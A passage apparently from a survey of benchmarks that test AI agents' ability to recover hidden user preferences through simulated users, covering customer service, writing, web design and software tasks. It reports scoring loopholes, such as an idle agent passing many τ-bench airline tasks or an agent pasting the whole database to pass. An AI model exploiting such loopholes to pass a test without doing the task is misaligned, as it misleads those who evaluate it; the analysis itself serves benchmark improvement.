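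However, the comparison doesn't prove that the phone is responsible. The telecom goals are also simpler than the airline ones, with fewer conditional wishes to forget, and the researchers didn't run the same tasks with and without tools. They also hadn't yet applied the method to the airline and retail tasks. A phone can report its signal strength, but it is hard to see how a tool could settle most of what those customers want, such as whether Ivan would accept a refund to his credit card.

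The telecom tasks also show how much of an agent's difficulty comes from working through a customer. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. Its telecom score rose by 18 percentage points when it could operate the phone itself, with no customer involved. Agents also did better with a patient office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian who shares information only when specifically asked.

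For goals that can't be stored in a tool, *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check each of the simulated user's replies before the agent sees it. The checker sends a reply back for revision if the simulated user leaves the customer's role, departs from the instructions, gives in to the agent's persuasion or fails to correct a contradiction. A third model tracks which parts of the task are done. The share of conversations without a fault rose from 89% to 98% with one underlying model and from 94% to 97% with another. A model judge counted faults by the same four criteria the checker enforces, so these figures wouldn't reflect other faults, such as unnatural speech.

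### What the simulated user will reveal

Even a simulated user that follows its rules perfectly favours certain agents, depending on what the rules are.

| Test | When the user reveals a detail | What this rewards | How a person might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi | One per turn, whatever the agent does | Waiting, and combining details | Gives several at once, or gives up before the end |
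| VagueBench | Only if a question matches it | Naming the exact gap | Volunteers related details |
| MultiVerse | On a direct question, or to correct a wrong value | Asking, or stating assumptions before acting | Also repeats things the agent could look up |
| iPrefBench | Only what the agent asks for | Asking for no more than necessary, because the scoring penalises needless questions | Adds the party size when asked for the time |

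VagueBench is Zhang and colleagues' set of everyday queries with details removed. A complete query contains 4.6 details on average, and the agent has up to ten turns to recover the hidden ones. One measure divides the number of details recovered by the number of turns spent asking. Since a question can release every detail it matches, an agent that sends a list of six questions and gets six answers scores 6, while one that asks them one at a time scores 1. Many people would answer two items on such a list and ignore the rest. The measure also leaves out conversations in which the agent asked nothing, so readers also need the share of vague queries that prompted a question.

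In MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues describe their simulated user as deliberately "reticent". Across 199 multi-turn tasks it holds 268 hidden items, usually one per task, such as the new time for a family dinner. It answers direct questions about those items and declines all others, so the agent can't use it to get information that is in the user's calendar or email. But if the agent states a wrong time while the plan can still change, the simulated user may correct it. This is closer to ordinary conversation than responding only to questions, since people often check a guess by saying it aloud. Reviewers found no breach of the rules in 97 of 100 conversations. However, the simulated user's task is much simpler than a τ-bench customer's, because it has no chain of conditional wishes to remember.

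MultiVerse's annotators kept a task only if a randomly chosen strong model failed it without help. In the multi-turn tasks, they aimed for the model to fail because it didn't consult the user. Agents often failed to consult the user on these tasks, but the tasks were selected to provoke that mistake, so agents may make it less often on everyday requests.

*iPrefBench* adds a history of 3,051 past events on the user's phone. If the user asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in earlier bookings but has to ask for the time and the party size. The simulated user would also answer a question about the restaurant, so the scoring has to discourage unnecessary questions. Recall is the share of necessary details that the agent asked for, and precision is the share of its questions that obtained a new necessary detail. An agent that asks only for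 the restaurant and the time has a recall of 1/2, because it missed the party size, and a precision of 1/2, because it didn't need to ask about the restaurant.

Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, had a recall of 44% and a precision of 66%. It carried out 92% of the required operations but got everything right in only 48% of the 130 tasks. Where possible, the benchmark uses hidden values that differ from the apps' default settings, so agents seldom succeed by guessing instead of asking. Adding a separate clarification phase raised recall and task success but lowered precision. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much needless questions annoy users, which can't be measured with simulated users because they don't lose patience.

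None of these rules deals with timing, because in a text conversation each side waits for the other. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026), from the company that maintains the τ-bench series, describes a spoken version of the customer-service tasks. The simulated caller interrupts when it has heard enough, speaks up when the agent hesitates, and has adjustable patience settings. The voice agents solved 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, and 26–38% with noise, accents and realistic turn-taking.

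### Faults in the answer key

Even with a perfect simulated user, τ-bench's answer keys can be wrong. The experimenters know what each customer wants, but the correct final database also depends on the company's policy and the records, and they can make a mistake about either.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks and found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had solved only 35% of the airline tasks. In the tasks the idle agent passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. An agent that explains the rule and holds firm under pressure therefore gets the same score as one that sends an empty reply.

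When a customer's request is impossible, τ-bench passes even an agent that stays silent, although the customer needed an explanation. Li and colleagues had earlier made the opposite choice and failed even an agent that handled such a request honestly.

The audit found a smaller fault in the text search. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required answer is a passage copied word for word from the database, so an agent that pastes the entire database into the chat passes. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing suitable baselines next to benchmark results. For τ-bench, the score of an agent that does nothing would be one of the most useful baselines, since it shows how much of a result requires no work.

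Other errors make good agents fail. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page and offers the other 26 as a cleaned set. Some of the faulty answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. Other tasks request actions that are impossible because the dates have already passed, or describe the customer's wishes ambiguously. Only the ambiguous tasks leave the customer's intent uncertain, while the other faults are mistakes in working out what should follow from it.

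Later versions corrected many of these problems. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues separated what each customer knows from what they don't, and split the scoring into checks on the database, what the agent told the customer and the actions it took. They also ran the tasks and looked for goals that allowed more than one solution. In the telecom domain, a program assembles each task from small faults with known fixes. It confirms that the fixes solve the task and that all of them are needed, which should stop an agent that does nothing from passing.

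The older tasks had no such safeguard, and τ²-bench still contained the wrong keys that Vaghasiya and colleagues found. For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks again. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and Anthropic contributed several. The corrections replaced wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring. Scores from different versions therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the customer, the request and the hidden intent are the same.

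## Hidden preferences in writing, coding and design, 2024–2026

When the hidden intent is a taste or a finished piece of work, such as an email or a web page, the result can be close to what the user had in mind without being quite right, and two very different versions may please the user equally. A flight booking, by contrast, either matches what the customer wanted or doesn't, and a program can check it against a database. To measure how close the agent came, experimenters usually compare the result with a reference work, a finished example of what the user wants, or have a judge rate it.

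### Learning a taste from corrections

The simulated user in PRELUDE never states its preferences and only corrects the agent's drafts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed PRELUDE for a writing assistant that summarises documents or turns notes into emails. The researchers wrote one hidden preference for each of nine kinds of document. For example, the user wants news articles retold as playful stories for young children, Wikipedia pages cut down to bullet points, and film reviews in question-and-answer form. The agent sees each document but isn't told what kind it is.

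GPT-4 plays the user and knows the hidden preference. It first decides whether the draft already fits that preference, and rewrites it only if it doesn't. The researchers added the first step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including those that needed no change.

The cost of a draft is its edit distance from the corrected version, which is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If *y*₁ is the first draft and *y*₁′ is the user's version of it, the total cost over 200 documents is

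Δ(*y*₁, *y*₁′) + Δ(*y*₂, *y*₂′) + … + Δ(*y*₂₀₀, *y*₂₀₀′).

The researchers' agent, CIPHER, tries to reduce how much users have to edit by learning from their earlier edits. After each large edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as bullet points and a concise style. For a new document, the agent finds the most similar earlier ones and follows the descriptions it stored with them.

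On the summaries, the user's edits totalled 48,269 tokens with an agent that learned nothing, 32,974 with the best version of CIPHER, and 6,573 with an agent that knew the true preferences. For emails, the three figures were 31,103, 8,391 and 1,851. The summarising agent's description was closest to the correct preference in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had learned something about the user's taste but was still often wrong.

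Three people then edited a small sample of summaries, following the same written preferences. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in the fully informed agent's, which puts the two agents in the same order as GPT-4's edits did. But people changed only roughly 10 to 20 tokens in each of CIPHER's summaries, if the units are the same, while GPT-4 changed 165 on average. Edit distance depends on how heavily the editor rewrites as well as on the quality of the draft, so the simulated total is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how much work they would save a person.

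### A finished work as the hidden intent

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of training agents. The hidden intent in each task is a complete Python function or web page. The agent starts with a general description and has up to ten rounds of conversation with a simulated user who can see the finished function or page.

For the programming tasks, a Llama model wrote functions of up to 50 lines, with descriptions and tests, using text from the internet as inspiration. The researchers kept only functions that passed their own tests, and checked the 1,000 tasks in the test set by hand. The simulated user reads the hidden function and answers each of the agent's questions briefly in plain language, without writing code. The agent succeeds only if its function passes all ten unit tests.

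The 500 web design tasks use pages from an existing collection called WebSight. Here the agent shows the simulated user a draft page instead of asking questions in words. The simulated user compares a picture of the draft with the hidden page and describes the differences. To score the final page, the researchers use CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. If *a* and *b* are the lists for the two pages, their cosine similarity is

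cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so identical pages score 1.

GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to answer at once and on 40.4% when it could talk to the simulated user. On the web design tasks, conversation raised its average similarity score from 0.69 to 0.78. The useful range of that score is narrower than it appears, because a small Llama model reached 0.63 from the general description alone.

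Zhou and colleagues also used the hidden work during training. Their method, SWEET-RL, trains a second model, called a critic, which is given the reference and estimates how useful each of the agent's turns was. SWEET-RL raised the small Llama model's programming success from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. When the critic wasn't given the reference, success reached only 31.2%. These comparisons all used simulated users, so they don't show whether the trained model would also work better with people.

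A writing task in Wu, Galley and colleagues' *CollabLLM* (2025) uses finished articles in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini plays a person who wants one of 100 articles taken from the publishing site Medium. It receives the full text, with instructions to start with vague requests (for example, asking for an essay on climate change without mentioning the length), make occasional mistakes and avoid copying from the article. Unlike the simulated user in VagueBench, it has no list of details to release one by one, so GPT-4o-mini determines what to reveal.

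The researchers score the result with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. An agent could cover every point in the original and still get a low score for phrasing them differently.

### A page the user would have liked as much

Suppose a bakery owner asks for a web page for the shop. The hidden reference has a photo on the left, a green colour scheme, the opening hours and an order button, but the owner cares only about the hours and the button.

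One agent puts the photo on the right and makes the page blue. Another matches the look of the reference but leaves out the opening hours. In the table, 1 means a page has a feature and 0 means it doesn't.

| Page | Photo left | Photo right | Green | Blue | Hours | Order button | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Different look, nothing missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
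| Same look, no opening hours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

The blue page, which would have satisfied the owner, shares two features with the reference. Both lists have length 2, so the similarity is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.50. The page without opening hours, which would not have satisfied the owner, shares three features and its list has length √3, so it scores higher, at 3 / (2 × √3) = 0.87.

CLIP's numbers don't stand for separate features like these, so real scores would differ. But CLIP has the same limitation, since it compares how pages look and has no information about which differences the owner minds.

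In ColBench, the simulated user's job is to report differences from the reference page, so it would object to the blue page, which the real owner might have accepted at once. An agent can score well by following every objection until its page matches the reference, so the test partly measures how well the agent can copy a page from a verbal description.

Unit tests are more forgiving because they accept any code that behaves as required, but they can still enforce arbitrary choices. If the reference function returns zero for an empty list, an agent whose function returns an error message fails, even if the user would have accepted either. The agent can ask about this, though, and the simulated user can find the answer in the reference function.

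Zhou and colleagues accept that a real person might have only a general idea of the finished product, but argue that assuming a clear reference is still reasonable because it makes the test much more reliable. The simulated user can look up answers instead of inventing them. The same page also always gets the same score, which is an advantage over model judges, whose verdicts can change from one run to the next.

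The argument is strongest for ColBench's main purpose, comparing ways of training the same model. Each method faces the same arbitrary details, which should cancel out much of the unfairness. Less of it cancels out when comparing agents with different habits, because an agent whose usual layout resembles the WebSight pages starts with an advantage. A repeatable score also can't show whether users would like the page, so the experimenters would have to ask people.

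### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu and colleagues trained an assistant partly on how close its output came to a reference, then asked people to evaluate it. They argued that ordinary training discourages questions because it rewards each reply separately. For example, when a user asks for code to split a text file into words, a model that writes code straight away seems more helpful than one that asks how to treat punctuation. But the code may rest on wrong guesses that the user then has to correct.

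CollabLLM therefore rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, the researchers simulate three possible continuations, looking two turns ahead, and average their rewards. The reward for one conversation is

*R* = *S* − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + *J*.

*S* measures how well the result matches the reference, for example by an article's BLEU score. The middle term, scaled by *λ* and capped at 1, penalizes the assistant for making the user read and write too much. *J* is a model judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was. A question from the assistant earns nothing for the result at first, but it can earn more than a hasty answer once the simulated user has replied.

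The researchers trained a small Llama model in this way. Its BLEU score on the articles rose from 32.2 to between 35.2 and 38.5, depending on the training method. The original model scored 35.0 when it was simply instructed to ask questions. The judge's rating for interactivity rose much more, from 46 to as high as 92 out of 100, but part of that increase only reflects the training objective, since the reward includes a rating of engagement.

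In the test with people, 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, personal statement or piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. They chose a topic from a list, made notes and then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. There was no reference text, so they judged the document by their own taste. About 57% of those who used CollabLLM gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% of those who used the original model, and they finished about 10% sooner.

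This is evidence that training with a hidden reference can produce an assistant people prefer even when there is no reference to match. It doesn't show how much the reference contributed, because the reward also included the judge's rating and the penalty for length. The participants had also made notes beforehand, which gave them answers to the assistant's questions. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that CollabLLM's clarifying questions were less effective with simulated users who hadn't yet worked out what they wanted.

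### Hints instead of answers

Even people who know what they want often express it indirectly. A traveller who says their schedule is always packed may mean they want a direct flight. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can work out preferences from such remarks.

The researchers collected 82 preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, with about 900 indirect ways to express them. A program combines them at random into trips. The simulated user, GPT-4o, knows all the preferences for a trip but opens with only the basic plan. How it replies depends on what the agent says:

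- If the agent asks a specific question about one of the preferences, the simulated user hints at the answer.
- If the question is specific but the user has no such preference, it says so.
- If the question is too general, it asks the agent to be more precise.
- If the agent talks about something else, it continues the conversation without revealing anything.

After three turns in a row without a successful question, the simulated user volunteers a hint about one of the remaining preferences. This keeps the conversation moving, and the researchers count these hints separately from what the agent learned by asking.

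The rule for general questions is stricter than most people would be. "Do you have any preferences for the car?" counts as too vague, so an agent gets nothing for opening with it, although many travellers would answer by asking for something small or automatic.

For each part of the trip, the agent chooses from a list with three suitable options, ten that break at least one preference and five that are absurd or irrelevant, such as a flight that lasts 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two score 0.8 and everything else scores 0. If the agent picks the cheapest suitable hotel and a suitable but more expensive flight, it scores (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. This scoring is fairer than comparing each choice with a single reference answer because more than one choice can be right.

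Qian and colleagues tested eleven models. In the main version of the test, an agent could suggest only one option for each part of the trip. In an easier version, it could suggest several, and only the best one counted.

| Model | Score with one suggestion | Preferences revealed | Score with several suggestions | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
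| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |

GPT-4o's score more than doubled in the easier version, although it learned less about the user. It had more chances to include a suitable option by luck. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most about the user in both versions but had the lowest score of the three, so finding out a preference didn't guarantee a good choice. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because the simulated user was also GPT-4o.

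An agent that ignored the five absurd options and picked at random from the other 13 would score (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 13 = 0.20 on average. Eight of the eleven models scored 0.21 or less when they had one suggestion, which is little or no better than guessing. The search tool failed every fifth time, which may partly explain the low scores.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the users were simulated, so these scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents would serve real travellers. The tasks are still used. *UserRL* (2025) made the travel task one of eight environments for training agents, and *EAU* (October 2026) evaluates its agents on those environments and on ColBench. Agents trained with a simulated user may also learn its habits, including its refusal to answer general questions.

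### Preferences about how the agent works

Some users care about how the agent talks to them as well as the result. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents UserVille, which gives each simulated user one of 20 preferences about the conversation. For example, a user may want no questions, questions only at the start, or messages in a particular data format. The tasks are software problems and difficult web searches, which a language model has made vague by removing details.

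The simulated user sees the original request and rates how much effort each question demands. A question is easy if the original request contains the answer. It wastes the user's time if the user can only reply "I don't know", and the worst rating goes to questions the user would have to research. A conversation passes on effort only if every question was easy, and it fails if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything. Simple rules check six of the 20 preferences, such as a limit on the number of questions, and a model judge checks the other 14.

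On the software task, the agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing. Sun and colleagues trained an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, with separate rewards for the result, for limiting the user's effort and for following the user's preference.

| Agent | Finding the right functions | Low effort for the user | Following the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.1 | 11.4 | 53.0 |
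| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B after training | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

GPT-5 did the task well but rarely followed the user's preference when it asked questions. The last column excludes conversations in which the agent asked no questions, so it covers a different set for each agent.

Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent with other models playing the user. Its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its effort score ranged from 74.9 with GPT-4o to 89.5 with GPT-5. They describe the results as robust, which is fair for the task score. The effort score is less stable because changing the model that answers the agent's questions also changes the model that rates them.

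The agents differed less with human users than in the simulation, and the trained agent's large lead over GPT-5 disappeared. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience, who each fixed software problems with one of three agents. Participants could see the full problem and its correct solution. They gave the trained agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.79 for GPT-5 and 3.45 for the untrained model.

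This is partly because GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained agent only 71%. The trained agent had also been trained to find functions, while the participants wanted complete repairs. But it also asked the participants more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, though it had rarely asked them in training. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to the difference between simulated and real effort.

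### Many users for the same project

SpecBench addresses the problem of a single reference answer by letting the answer vary by user. The benchmark, which Wang, Han and colleagues introduced in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users who differ in technical experience, priorities and how clearly they know their goals. The agent has to work out what each user wants built, but doesn't have to write the software.

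Each project comes with 80 multiple-choice questions about the design, such as how users should recover deleted files. The simulated user answers them in advance, and its answers become the hidden intent. If it answers that it has no strong preference, the question isn't scored. In the bakery example, this would remove the colour and the position of the photo from the score.

The agent reads a summary of the user's past conversations, asks up to ten questions and then predicts the answers. In a second task, it writes a full specification with the user's help. The simulated user first lists what it wants and doesn't want in each section, and a panel of model judges rates the specification for qualities such as coverage, precision and useful new ideas.

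Wang and colleagues tested three existing agents, two of which ran on newer models than those in the other tests, though still older than the strongest models of late 2026. Asking ten questions improved predictions in 80% of cases for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, 78% for Cursor's agent with GPT-5.4-mini, and 61% for Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini CLI stopped asking early in 17% of runs. On the specifications, the agents scored 4.24, 4.19 and 3.52 out of 5, respectively.

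Wang and colleagues' own agent, Buddy, scored 4.28 with the same Claude model and asked far fewer questions. It creates three simulated users of its own from the user's past conversations, accepts a design choice if all three confidently agree, and asks the user about the rest. Its quality lead over Claude Code is too small to mean much, but being asked fewer questions would matter to a busy person.

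SpecBench avoids a single reference for everyone, but its answer keys are partly arbitrary. A short description of a person can't settle 80 design questions. For example, knowing that someone is a beginner who wants low costs doesn't determine how they would want to search their files. A language model fills in the rest, and its answers might differ if the researchers ran it again. An agent can then lose points for failing to predict an arbitrary choice, much as it can in ColBench for choosing a different colour.

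## Software tasks with details withheld, 2025–2026

In SpecBench, a language model invents many of the answers that count as the user's intent. Researchers can avoid this by starting from bug reports that people wrote. SWE-bench Verified, the expert-screened version of SWE-bench, has 500 such reports with unit tests, so researchers only have to remove details.

### Shortened bug reports

For Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten all 500 reports into summaries meant to convey the general problem but omit so much detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it. One summary describes a method that fails on byte strings (raw data rather than text) while a similar method handles them, but omits the failing method's name, `Header.fromstring`. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original.

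Agents worked under three conditions. In the full condition, they had the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden condition, they had only the summary. In the interaction condition, they had the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o. The simulated user had the report, the discussion and a list of the files to change. It answered only from this material and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. It had at most three exchanges with the agent and never looked at the code, unlike the simulated developers in later tests, who review work over many turns.

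In the main experiment, the prompt for the interaction condition told agents that the user had withheld useful details and that they should ask for them. Without this instruction, agents almost never asked. Even with it, Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions, so the researchers had to give it a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. The results therefore show how well agents use answers, but not whether they would ask without being told to.

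| Model | Solved after asking | Compared with its full-information rate | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | not stated | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | about 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The approximate rates come from the paper's breakdown of results by the kind of question asked. The paper's text puts the two newest models in the opposite order from the breakdown, with 41.8% for Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder.

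Every model succeeded more often when it could ask questions than in the hidden condition, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none matched its full-information rate. The third column divides the success rate after asking by the rate with full information. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the loss the questions recovered, because an agent that never asks can also reach a high percentage if the summary alone is often enough to complete the task.

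Asking more questions didn't reliably improve results. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-v2 asked questions immediately, often about things they could have found in the code. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there was a known workaround, and learned little.

Including the list of files in the hidden intent is questionable, because people who report a bug know what went wrong but seldom know which files need changing. DeepSeek-v2 asked for file locations in 31% of cases and solved 13% of those, compared with under 5% of the rest. The list can explain only a little of the gain for the stronger models. Sonnet 4 asked for locations in 12% of cases and solved 67% of those, compared with 61% of the rest. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations, because it still searched the code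 for them.

### Artificial and natural vagueness

Vijayvargiya and colleagues defend both artificial parts of the design, the simulated user and the shortened reports. They say the simulated user is meant to supply information, not to imitate a person, though they accept that it may be more cooperative than real users. They use shortened reports rather than naturally vague ones because, if an agent did better after asking about one of those, nobody could tell whether the answer had filled a real gap or had helped in some other way.

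They compared their summaries with original SWE-bench reports that annotators had marked as underspecified. The original reports contain more code, error messages, file references and steps for reproducing the fault, and more half-finished sentences. One report about Django, a web framework, includes the names of the functions at fault and the command that triggers the problem. But some original reports are as bare as the summaries. One for SymPy, a mathematics library, contains only a request for a way to print a certain kind of function in plain text.

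The researchers argue that some of the differences may not matter. For example, agents can't open web links during the test, so losing them makes no difference. Losing error messages and code does matter, because an agent can use them to reproduce a fault and work out the rest. The summaries are therefore probably harder to work from than a typical vague report, and the gain from asking may be smaller in ordinary use. The summaries should also be easier to recognise as incomplete.

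### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full report or the summary at random and made questions optional. They told agents, in the mildest prompt, to ask if anything was unclear and, in the strongest, that success depended on having every detail. Agents should have asked questions only when they had the summary, but most models failed to distinguish the two. An agent that always asks, or never does, is right half the time.

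| Model | Accuracy, mildest prompt | Middle prompt | Strongest prompt | Summaries it didn't ask about (strongest) | Full reports it asked about (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
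| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 became clearly better at telling tasks with missing details from complete ones when the prompt was strongest. Llama asked questions on nearly every task, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed an agent that read the code at length before asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that models rarely recover if they don't engage early.

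Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to watch the work for signs of missing information and another to edit the code. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with underspecified versions of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for programmers that summarises the study, also gives the two reference points. Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with the complete reports. The silent agent had thus already reached 78% of the full-information rate (54.8 / 70.4), close to the "up to 80%" that Sonnet 3.5 reached in Ambig-SWE with questions. A more informative measure is the share of the loss that asking repairs:

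(rate after asking − rate without asking) / (full-information rate − rate without asking).

For the single agent, this is 6.4 / 15.6, or 41%. For the pair it is 14.6 / 15.6, or 94%.

The pair asked about 344 of the 500 problems. It solved 120 of the other 156, and the silent agent solved 121 of them, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking. On the 344, asking raised the success rate from 44% to 66%. The same set-up with another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% of all the problems, so the two score equally if the user's time is ignored. But the Kimi K2.6 version asked about 87% of the problems, with nearly nine questions each instead of three.

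An agent can solve almost as many problems as a fully informed one without finding every gap. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often fail to ask necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then filters out the ones that wouldn't change the code. With a limit of five questions, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. That comparison used a different benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench, so it doesn't contradict the 69.4% figure.

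### Deleting and blurring

A summary removes many details at once, so Ambig-SWE can't show which ones mattered. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues remove one or two at a time. A language model first divides a complete task into segments of four kinds: the goal, constraints on how to do the work, inputs such as files, and background context. It then rates how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority of a segment is

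criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and the agent can't infer it from the folder. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The researchers removed a segment from a task by deleting it, blurring it or replacing it with a generic phrase. For example, one task was to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code given. Deletion leaves only the request to change the background colour. Blurring replaces the colour with "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version uses "an appropriate color". The researchers then ran agents on the altered tasks and sorted the tasks by outcome, as described in the first section.

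Blurring did the most harm. Agents failed 173 blurred tasks on every attempt, compared with 151 with generic wording and 146 with deleted details. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas they may notice when a detail is missing. The published benchmark nevertheless uses only deletion.

The benchmark has 285 tasks with segments deleted: 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas (a test of tool use) and 85 from TheAgentCompany (a simulated office). A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The simulated user answers questions about the deleted segments and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. Averaged over the models, success on MCP-Atlas fell from 96% to 44% after deletion and rose to 73% when agents could ask questions. On TheAgentCompany, it fell from 66% to 30% and rose to 37%.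 On SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79%.

The drop is smaller for software partly because of how the tasks were selected. Agents had failed every attempt after the deletion on half of the MCP-Atlas tasks, but on only 31 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. The average gain is also small, but gains differ widely between models.

| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Complete tasks | Details deleted, no questions | Details deleted, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
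|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have recovered everything it lost, but its 69% without questions probably reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. It solved none of the 31 tasks in the always-failed group and all of the other 69, as expected if its own attempts had been used to sort them. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 without asking. GPT-5.2 might also have solved a few in a fresh set of attempts, so asking probably accounts for most, but not all, of its rise from 0% to 71% on that group. Success rates do vary between runs. A complete task entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.2 had solved it at least once, yet the model scored only 88% on the complete tasks in the table.

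Pu and colleagues also tested whether telling Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was changed how often it asked questions on MCP-Atlas. Under the usual prompt, the agent asked 186 questions in 300 attempts, which raised its partial-credit score by 23.3 percentage points. When the prompt said that the user was present and waiting to answer, and that the agent shouldn't guess, it asked 266 questions, 43% more, and gained 25.6 points, so most of the extra questions were of little value. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, because it held back some questions that would have helped.

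### Newer models and rules that nobody mentioned

The models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4. It ran each with four harnesses, the software that feeds information to a model and runs its tool calls. The 48 tasks come from two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench, and include setting folder permissions and writing reports from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. There were 20,160 runs in total.

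The researchers counted an agent as successful only if it finished the task and kept to the constraints, including those they had removed from its instructions. They scored these two requirements separately.

| Instruction | Finished | Kept to constraints | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
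| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
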